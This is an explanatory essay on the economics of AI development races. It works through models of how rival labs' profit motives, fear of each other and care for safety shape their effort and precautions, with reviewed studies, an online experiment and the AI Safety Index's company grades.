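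Profit is the strongest of the three motives per unit. At the efforts used here, an extra unit of profit from winning adds 0.56 to the gap, while an extra unit of D adds 0.44. Profit adds more because it depends on both beating Cedar and doing it soon. Concern over who wins therefore matters because it comes on top of profit and has no natural limit, since a lab can imagine a rival doing any amount of harm, while the size of the market limits what the lab can earn.

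### What happens when both labs respond

So far Cedar's effort has stayed fixed. In a real race each lab responds to the other, and the efforts settle at a point where neither wants to change. Substituting V into the condition for the best effort gives an equation for that point:

kx²/2 + k(r + y)x = rW + y(W − L)

The right-hand side contains both motives. Common benefit raises only the term rW, and rival-win harm raises only y(W − L). In the table, the profit of winning is 1, the discount rate is 0.05, and k is 25/7, chosen so that two labs that care only about profit settle at 0.20 each.

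| What the labs care about besides profit | Alder's effort | Cedar's effort | Average wait | Chance that Alder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.5 years | 50% |
| Both add B = 1 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 2.1 years | 50% |
| Both add D = 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 1.4 years | 50% |
| Only Alder adds B = 1 | 0.231 | 0.205 | 2.3 years | 53% |
| Only Alder adds D = 1 | 0.318 | 0.216 | 1.9 years | 59% |

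Common benefit raises each lab's effort by about a sixth when both labs have it. An equally large fear of the rival raises it by more than four fifths. Doubling the profit of winning would raise effort slightly more, to 0.388.

When both labs fear each other, each more than triples its yearly spending, but neither becomes more likely to win. The extra effort changes only the date of the win. Each lab is worse off by its own values, since the race is worth −0.31 to it at the higher efforts and would be worth −0.16 if both had stayed at 0.20. But Alder would do even worse by dropping out, because it would get −0.88 if Cedar continued at 0.366.

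If only Alder has this fear, it speeds up and its chance of winning rises to 59%. Cedar also speeds up, from 0.200 to 0.216, even though it cares only about profit, because a faster rival makes its own position in the race less secure.

Fear can also keep a lab in a race that loses money. A lab that cares only about profit will never plan to spend more than it expects to earn, because it can always stop. When both labs have a D of more than about 2.1, roughly twice the profit of winning, each spends more than it expects to earn but still prefers to continue. Labs with this motive may therefore need patient investors or patrons like OpenAI's first donors to cover the loss.

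Two labs with no profit motive, only a D of 1, could still end up racing to keep the technology from each other. If each were certain that the other would never start, neither would have a reason to start. But if Cedar makes an effort of only 0.01, Alder's best reply is about 0.036, which gives Cedar a reason to increase its own effort. They settle at about 0.153 each.

The comparison at given efforts is fairly robust because it doesn't involve the cost of speed. It would hold under any smooth cost function in which each further gain in speed costs more than the last. The efforts in the table do depend on the cost function chosen, and they would change if the cost of speed rose more steeply.

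### Chasing a rival or letting it deliver

The two motives also differ in how a lab reacts when its rival speeds up. Doraszelski shows that a company in this kind of race speeds up in response if V, the value of still being in the race, is greater than what the company would get by losing, because the rival's win would leave it worse off. If losing is worth more than V, the company eases off, because the rival's win would leave it better off. He calls the first situation a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

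His examples show how strong the effect can be. Two companies race for a patent worth 0.23 with a discount rate of 5%. If the loser gets nothing, each makes an effort of 0.167, about twice what would be best for the two of them together. If the loser can copy the invention at once and also gets 0.23, each makes an effort of only 0.073, a little over half of what would be best for them together. The prize for winning is the same in both cases, so the difference in effort comes entirely from what the loser gets.

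Common benefit makes losing more like the second case, and fear of a rival takes a lab further in the direction of the first. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, have a useful way of separating the two. They extended Lee and Wilde's model and found that the outcome of a race between companies, or countries, depends on the strength of two forces, the profit incentive and the competitive threat. The profit incentive is the effort a company would make if it had no rival. The competitive threat is the effort it would make if its rival were moving infinitely fast, so that it would lose almost at once unless it won first. For Alder, with the same inputs as before, the two come out as follows:

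| Alder's stakes | Effort with no rival | Effort with an infinitely fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of 1 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Profit of 1 and B = 1 | 0.192 | 0.28 |
| Profit of 1 and D = 1 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

Common benefit affects effort only through the profit incentive. It makes Alder work harder when Alder is alone, because patients would otherwise get nothing, but has no effect when Cedar is about to deliver. Fear of Cedar works only through the competitive threat, so a lab whose only worry is a reckless competitor has no more reason to hurry than an ordinary company until that competitor appears.

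A lab that values patients highly enough will slow down when its rival speeds up. With these inputs, that happens once B exceeds 2.8 times the profit of winning. At B = 10, Alder's effort falls from about 0.44 to 0.41 when Cedar's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Alder still works harder than a company that wants only profit, but it welcomes Cedar's progress and lets Cedar do more of the work. With a D of 1 and no concern for patients, Alder would instead raise its effort from 0.31 to 0.37.

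A real lab's spending after a competitor's breakthrough is therefore some evidence of its motives. If it buys more chips and raises pay, it is acting on profit or on concern over who wins. This doesn't show which, because in this model a company that wants only profit also tries to catch up, though less hard than one that cares who wins.

### Prizes that hurt when somebody else gets them

Other economists have studied the same force outside the race model. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains the best-known case, which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982. A monopolist and a newcomer both want to patent a new technology, and the one that spends more on research gets the patent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monopolist earns 10 while it is alone, and that the two would earn 4 each if they competed. The newcomer will pay up to 4 for the patent. The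 monopolist will pay up to 6, because losing the patent would cut its profit from 10 to 4. It can therefore outbid the newcomer even if it would make no better use of the technology.

The monopolist's calculation has the same form as Alder's, although the monopolist fears only for its own profit and so isn't concerned about who wins in the sense used here. How much it will spend depends on how much better off it would be if it won than if its rival did, and that difference includes the damage from the rival's success.

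Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the bigger spender winning for certain. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that research is uncertain, and in her model the existing monopolist gets the patent less than half the time. Gilbert attributes this to the monopolist's existing profits, which give it little reason to make its own product obsolete if the newcomer is unlikely to succeed soon. He adds that the pre-emptive motive can return if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. In some numerical examples of that kind, the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the newcomer, even under uncertainty. The exchange supports the weaker claim that fear of a rival's success raises effort to the extent that the rival is likely to succeed, as the term D × y also implies.

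Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out another way to avoid pre-emption. If the patent can be sold afterwards, the monopolist doesn't have to outspend the newcomer, and the more efficient researcher does the work and wins the race. Alder might likewise let Cedar make the breakthrough and then buy it. With a profit of 1 and a D of 1, Alder would pay up to 2 to turn Cedar's victory into its own, and a Cedar that wanted only profit would accept anything above 1. But a Cedar that feared Alder equally would want at least 2. Mutual fear therefore prevents a deal that two commercial companies could make.

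*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) gives an explicit example of harm from a rival's success. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but they feared that other countries would get weapons or nuclear material, so both paid Ukraine to disarm. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and another $200 million.

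Jehiel and colleagues' model generalises this case. One seller has an object, and each buyer suffers a loss that depends on which other buyer gets it. A buyer will pay up to its own value for the object plus the worst loss it could suffer if another buyer got it. If Alder values a technology at 10 and would lose 30 if Cedar bought it, Alder will bid up to 40. If Alder instead valued the patients' gain at 30, whoever bought the technology, and knew that Cedar would otherwise buy it, Alder would bid no more than 10, because the patients would gain either way. Jehiel and colleagues note that when other people's purchases are beneficial, buyers have an incentive to free-ride by letting somebody else pay.

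A buyer's bid to keep an object from a rival doesn't depend on how useful the object is to the buyer. The United States, for example, paid for missiles it would never have fired. When a sale would do enough harm, the seller earns most by selling to nobody and collecting a payment from everyone who feared a sale. No single seller owns advanced AI, so nobody can collect such payments for keeping it off the market. But researchers and chip-makers sell things that several labs want, and a lab will pay them more if it fears what a particular rival would do with their help. Some of the extra effort this fear causes may therefore go into higher pay for researchers and higher chip prices instead of faster progress.

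### Who would win instead

With two labs, Alder's defeat always means Cedar's victory, but with more, the stake depends on who is likely to win if Alder doesn't. Suppose a third lab, Birch, joins the race and Alder fears only Cedar. The incentive from D then depends on Cedar's share of the total effort, so Birch's progress reduces that incentive.

In the race model, suppose Cedar and Birch each make an effort of 0.2, and Alder has a profit of 1 and a D of 1. Against Cedar alone, Alder's best effort is 0.311. If Birch joins and Alder distrusts it as much as Cedar, Alder's best effort rises to 0.374. If Alder instead thinks Birch is as careful as itself, its best effort falls slightly, to 0.303, even though Birch competes for the same profit. A lab interested only in profit would have raised its effort from 0.200 to 0.224 when Birch joined. The rule about V and L applies to each rival separately,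 so Alder competes harder in response to a rival whose victory would be worse than the present race and less hard in response to one whose victory would be better.

OpenAI's 2018 charter amounted to a promise to leave the race to a rival it trusted to develop AI safely. But the founders of the leading labs have rarely seen a rival they trusted that much, and Amodei's group treated OpenAI itself as a rival it did not trust.

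Giving ground to a trusted rival saves money, but it can also help the rival that both careful labs fear. *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster, 1993) studies contests in which players care who wins if they lose. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) discusses Linster's examples and defines a player's "reach" towards a rival as the value it places on winning minus the value it places on that rival's victory, which is the most it would spend to win instead of that rival. Alder's reach towards Cedar includes D, while its reach towards a trusted Birch may be very small.

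In one of Linster's examples, three players spend money on a contest and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Winning is worth 1 to each. Two of the players are like-minded, and each values the other's victory at γ, a number between 0 and 1. The outsider gets nothing from either of their victories, nor they from his. The like-minded players each spend 2/(3 + γ)², and the outsider spends 1 + γ times as much as one of them. His chance of winning is therefore

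(1 + γ) / (3 + γ)

When γ is 0, no player cares which rival wins, and each has a one-in-three chance. The outsider's chance rises to 43% when γ is 0.5 and approaches one half as γ approaches 1. At that limit, the two like-minded players together spend only as much as one player would spend against the outsider, because each leaves part of the work to the other. A second careful lab might therefore add very little to the careful side's total effort if the first trusts it fully.

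Klose and Kovenock replaced the lottery with a rule under which the biggest spender always wins and everyone pays. One like-minded player may then stay out. In that case, the outsider beats the other like-minded player half the time, and the player who stayed out does better than both. All three may also take part, and the model does not determine which outcome occurs. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, similarly found that some buyers in a market do best by staying away, even though another buyer's purchase still harms them.

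In Klose and Kovenock's other main case, two players are far apart and a third stands between them. Each extreme player would much prefer the middle player to win than the other extreme, and a win for the middle player would also create the greatest total value. Yet if the biggest spender always wins, the middle player spends nothing and never wins. Each extreme player loses most if the other wins, so both are willing to outspend the middle player, who has less to lose. This holds even with many players in the middle. Under the lottery rule, the middle player takes part and sometimes wins, so the result depends on how decisive spending is.

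If AI races work like this, the labs that try hardest will tend to be those that most dread each other winning, and a lab whose win the others could accept might drop out early. The result only suggests how labs might behave, since real labs have different budgets and costs. In *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, Klose and Kovenock (2015) note that a tight enough limit on an extreme player's budget could give the middle player a better chance. They also show that the usual outcome, with two active players, survives if the players care only a little about who else wins, so mild preferences may make no difference.

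### One finish line and known stakes

The race model treats progress as pure chance. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in models of this type past research has no bearing on a company's current effort, so a lab that has worked for ten years is no closer to the breakthrough than one that began yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. AI labs, however, do build on their own earlier models, data and skills.

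When experience counts, different models give different results. In some that Gilbert describes, a company that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then proceed as if it were alone. In others, the leader relaxes and the follower works harder to catch up. Gilbert also notes that a company can hold the advantage without having done the most research if it values the prize more than its rivals do. Fear of a rival could give a lab this advantage, and might keep it in a race that a commercial company would have abandoned. But it could also make a confident leader's competitors give up sooner, which would slow the field down. We can't tell from the basic model which effect is larger.

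The model also assumes a single race, after which the winner keeps W and the loser is left with L permanently. If the lead keeps changing hands instead, D shrinks, and so does the profit from each win. Common benefit is less affected, because patients keep the drugs whoever is ahead next year. The calculation therefore fits best if one lead becomes permanent. In a long series of small races, the gap between the two motives could be much narrower than fourfold.

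Alder also knows its stakes exactly, whereas a real lab has to guess how much harm a rival would do. None of these models measures D for Anthropic, OpenAI or anyone else. If a lab overestimates the harm, it puts too much effort into speed by its own standards and leads its rivals to speed up too, without any benefit.

Finally, labs in this model choose only how fast to go. The breakthrough is equally safe at every speed, and Alder's victory is always harmless. A real lab can also speed up by cutting precautions, which may cause the disaster it wanted to prevent.

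## What the race does to a careful lab's own precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models the choice between speed and precautions. In the model, hostile labs can race to a probable disaster even though they all want to avoid it. With a small change, the model also describes a careful lab that joins the race to keep a hostile one from winning.

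### Trading precautions for speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
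- A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity (e) measures how bad a team finds another team's safe success. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity includes lost profit as well as concern over who wins, so a purely commercial lab would have some too.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team gains more by dropping all its precautions than by having the best researchers instead of the worst. If μ is 5, capability matters much more, and dropping precautions brings little advantage.

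Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If Alder trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to Alder and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the trim brings in εes/μ. But Alder would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. That costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

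s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 leads both teams to choose 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.75 the risk is 33%, and at 0.5 it is zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### What the labs know about one another

The teams take greater risks when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). A weak team cuts safety more because it seldom wins and so rarely bears the consequences.

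If all capabilities are public, precautions depend on the leader's margin. Suppose that Alder leads Cedar in capability by Δ. Cedar can win only by setting its precautions more than Δ below Alder's. It stops trying when winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting Alder win, which happens when s − Δ = (1 − e)s. Alder's precautions are therefore

s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, Alder can take precautions of up to 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.2.

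The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut precautions and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

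Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more companies shifts it toward speed. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

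In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, using a number m to set how decisive a lead is. A country with a 0.2 lead in score wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

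They illustrate the trade-off with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. People raced because they overestimated Germany, and Einstein, quoted in Newsweek in 1947, said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

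Today's leading AI labs keep some models private for months, but they publish test results and seldom lead by much. This puts them closer to the case where capabilities are public and the lead is small. In that case, the risk is high in the original model, but in the version with luck it is high only if small leads decide the race.

### Paying the losers

If enmity drives the danger, labs could reduce it by sharing the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to test this. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, labs promise in advance to give a share τ of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner keeps less, and the losers benefit somewhat from its success.

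The labs may not value these donations fully. Let w be how bad they find a donation of the whole prize, on the same scale as enmity. The clause then multiplies the enmity between them by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

If enmity starts at 0.5 and w is 0.4, the labs can lower enmity to about 0.31 by pledging half the prize. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its precautions from 0.4 to 0.64.

Bova and colleagues found that such a pledge often benefits the labs that make it. With two labs, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, both labs expect to be better off if they pledge everything, as long as w is no more than about 0.4. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed it, so no lab would bind itself alone. But a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise.

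Bova and colleagues assume that the labs can divide the prize. Dividing it suits a lab that minds losing because it wants the money. It would have done much less to ease Musk's fear that DeepMind would rule the world, because a donation to charity doesn't give anyone a say in what the winner does with its AI.

### A careful lab meets a hostile one

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had a more lopsided race in mind, between a careful lab and a rival they distrusted. Suppose there are two labs, Alder and Cedar. Alder has an enmity of 0, so it cares only whether the winner's AI is safe, while Cedar has an enmity of 1. Suppose also that μ is 0.5 and that neither lab knows its own capability or the other's. The results below for Alder and Cedar are this reference's own calculations from the model's payoffs, except where a named work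 gives them.

If Alder takes more precautions than Cedar by an amount d, its chance of winning is

(μ − d)² / (2μ²)

This is one half when d is 0 and falls to zero when d reaches μ. If Alder starts with its precautions at 1, Cedar does best by setting its own at 0.77, because cutting them further would make its own victory too dangerous. Cedar then wins 85% of the time, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 81%.

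If Alder trimmed its precautions to 0.94 and Cedar left its own unchanged, Alder would win more often while remaining the safer lab, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 80.8% to 81.1%. But Cedar would respond by cutting its precautions to 0.73, which would lower the chance to 76%. Alder would then have a reason to trim again, and the two would stop only when Alder was at 0.75 and Cedar at 0.58.

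| Situation | Alder's precautions | Cedar's precautions | Alder's chance of winning | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder holds firm | 1.00 | 0.77 | 15% | 81% |
| Alder trims, Cedar stands still | 0.94 | 0.77 | 22% | 81% |
| Alder trims, Cedar replies | 0.94 | 0.73 | 16% | 76% |
| Neither wants to change further | 0.75 | 0.58 | 22% | 62% |

Alder is trying only to prevent a disaster, with no desire for profit or ill will toward Cedar, yet it ends up dropping a quarter of its precautions. This is an exception to the claim by Askell and colleagues that motives other than profit rarely push against responsible development. Each of Alder's cuts makes sense if Cedar's precautions stay the same, but the two labs' cuts together nearly double the risk, from 19% to 38%.

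Alder could keep the lower risk if Cedar believed that Alder would never trim its precautions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own model. According to the University of Chicago, they find that if a company convincingly commits to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But Alder would find it hard to convince anyone, because it always has a small, well-meant reason to break its promise.

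Keeping full precautions matters even more when both labs know that Alder is narrowly ahead. If Alder leads by 0.1 and each lab keeps reacting to the other, Cedar drops its precautions to nothing and Alder stays in front with precautions of 0.1, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 10%. If Alder instead kept full precautions and accepted defeat, Cedar could win with precautions of just under 0.9. A lab that cared only about safety would do better to give up such a lead, and to defend a lead only if it were larger than 0.5. If Alder were behind, it would put no pressure on Cedar, because it could overtake only by being less safe than Cedar.

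### Where conduct-based concern stops

Alder never cuts its precautions all the way to Cedar's level. Its concern is conduct-based, so its gain from winning is the difference between its level of precautions and Cedar's. Each cut makes Alder more likely to win but makes its victory less of an improvement over Cedar's. In this model, Alder stops cutting when its precautions are still μ/3 above Cedar's, or about 0.17 here.

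A control-based concern has no such limit. If Alder also minds what Cedar would do with a safe AI, Alder still gains from winning when both labs are equally careful. If Alder's enmity is 0.5, its precautions fall to 0.39 and Cedar's to 0.34, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 36%. If Alder is as hostile as Cedar, both labs choose precautions of 0.25 and the chance is 25%.

A similar gap appears in Tan's (2025) model of when labs release their systems, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan assumes that waiting gives a lab time for safety research, that the first lab to release takes almost everything, and that a catastrophe would hurt both labs equally. If both would release equally safe systems, the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out of the decision. A lab then releases as soon as the value of the system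 exceeds I/p, where I is the cost of releasing it and p is the chance that it is safe.

With a release cost of 10 and a 90% chance of safety, a lab releases once the system is worth about 11. If the lab would lose 500 in a catastrophe, release justifies the risk only when the system is worth about 67. Between those values, the lab releases at an expected loss because it thinks its rival will release if it doesn't. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

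Now suppose that Alder thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and Cedar's only 80%. Going first then has an extra value to Alder, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

cost of a catastrophe × (Alder's chance of safety − Cedar's chance of safety)

This is the rival-win harm D from the effort model, worked out for a lab with a conduct-based concern. If the harm from a catastrophe would be 50, the premium is 5, and Alder releases once its system is worth about 5.6 instead of 11. If the harm would be 100, Alder releases even a system worth nothing. The labs that most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to release early, if they think they are safer than their rivals. Sharing the prize would weaken the commercial reason to go first, but the saviour premium would remain.

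Tan's results depend on the assumption that Cedar will release if Alder waits. He contrasts them with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose, before the race begins, whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that his model applies once a race is under way. His model may describe the present better, but it leaves out the possibility that a lab's restraint would change its rival's plans.

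The premium also depends on Alder's beliefs about the two systems, and those beliefs may be wrong. If Alder overestimates the probability that its own system is safe by 25 percentage points, it will cut its precautions to Cedar's level. Both labs will then settle at 0.25, and the risk of disaster will be 75%, the same as under complete enmity. Underestimating Cedar's safety by the same amount has the same effect.

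Tan finds the saviour's reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. These leaders can't all be right that their own lab is the safest. Tan also includes Sam Altman's remarks about AI under authoritarian control, although those express a concern about who controls AI.

### Careless by disposition or by pressure

Cedar cuts its precautions in this model only because Alder is racing it. Alone, Cedar would be certain to win, so it would gain nothing from speed and would take full precautions. Alder's entry therefore lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 100% to 81% if Alder keeps to its own precautions, and to 62% if it doesn't, even though Alder is the more careful lab in both cases.

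A rival may also be careless by disposition. Its managers may not believe in the danger, or may not mind it, as Musk claims Larry Page did not. Such a rival keeps its precautions at the same level whoever else is racing. Alder's entry can then only help, because Alder sometimes wins in its place. But the benefit is small. It equals the difference in precautions multiplied by Alder's chance of winning:

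d × (μ − d)² / (2μ²)

This is largest when d is μ/3, where it equals 2μ/27, or about 4 percentage points when μ is 0.5. The more careful Alder is, the less often it wins, so it can't have both a large safety advantage and a good chance of winning.

Alder also has to reduce its own precautions to get those 4 points. If Cedar stays at 0.3 whatever happens, Alder never wins with full precautions, so its presence makes no difference. It has to lower them to 0.47, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 30% to about 34%. Alder should therefore move most of the way toward its rival's standard if the rival is careless by disposition, but hold firm, or better still stay out, if the rival is careless under pressure. A lab that misjudges its rival may do harm with a policy that would have been right against another one.

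Most of this pessimism comes from the low value of μ, which makes cutting corners very effective. At μ = 5, a Cedar that responds to pressure keeps full precautions even when Alder races it. Against a Cedar that always stays at 0.5, Alder can keep full precautions, win about 40% of the time and raise the chance of avoiding disaster by 20 percentage points. The founders' argument is therefore much stronger if precautions slow a lab only slightly.

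Founders who believe AI is coming anyway may object that Cedar is seldom alone. One careful newcomer makes almost no difference in a field that is already hostile. Suppose two labs with an enmity of 1 are already racing, with precautions of 0.25 each and a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. If Alder joins as a third lab with full precautions, it never wins, and the chance stays at 25%. If it adjusts its precautions to compete, the hostile labs cut theirs a little further, and the chance falls to 23%.

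If Alder replaces one of the two hostile labs instead of adding to the field, perhaps by hiring away its researchers, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 25% to 62%, or to 81% if Alder holds firm on its precautions. The model therefore supports replacing a careless competitor far more strongly than entering the race alongside one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one kind of new entrant, a cautious public project, which they find can improve matters in some environments. The University of Chicago describes how a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed could encourage private competitors to take more care. Such a project could keep its precautions more easily than Alder, because it wouldn't need to win customers or investors to survive.

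### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

These models don't show how people behave. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. The game is related to the safe-or-unsafe race in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, where simulated developers played unsafe less often when a few of them had many more competitors than the rest.

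In each round, the two players each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

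Unsafe moves carried a private risk. A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, as their analysis of the game's best strategies also implies, but the average shares of Unsafe choices from the second round on were 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

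The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This rate differs from the other groups' by about eight points, which is barely statistically significant. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the table of averages makes it clear. The groups also took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

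The more interesting results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8 for players who had themselves just played Safe, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. In the type of model they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

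The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. In the simpler analysis that averages over these situations, being ahead was, if anything, associated with choosing Unsafe slightly more often. The data fit a fear of falling behind among cautious players, but they don't show that falling behind generally makes people reckless.

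Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several limits. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies also have boards, regulators, reputations and months to decide, unlike people playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds.

The players also had no reason to care who won except the prize, so the experiment provides little evidence about concern over who wins. It is more informative about the difference between pressure and disposition. Players seem to have responded to caution with some caution of their own, which modestly supports the idea that a careful lab can influence its rival. But more than half of all choices were Unsafe even at the highest risk. Measuring the effect of concern over who wins would require a new experiment with one group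 that races alone and another whose members lose money when a particular rival succeeds.

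## How different the rivals are, and who judges it

A lab with a conduct-based concern has an extra reason to race only if its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In the models, Alder knew how large this difference was, but real labs have to estimate it. Several outside organisations have tried to measure parts of it, and have found big differences between the best and worst AI companies but much smaller ones among the companies most likely to win.

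### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The table gives the results overall and for four of the domains.

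| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C− | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | D | F |
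| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− | F |

The scores range over 2.33 points, but the top three companies are within 0.65 of one another. Anthropic leads OpenAI mainly because of its governance, openness and record on present-day harms. The two have the same grade in existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. A founder who wants to prevent a loss of control should care most about this domain, where no company got more than a D+ and Google DeepMind was only one step behind the two leaders. Reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement. The index also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

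Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher on the index than the American company xAI. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Even so, the index gives little reason to assume that a Chinese lab will be more careless than an American one. The grades have little bearing on concerns about the Chinese government controlling AI.

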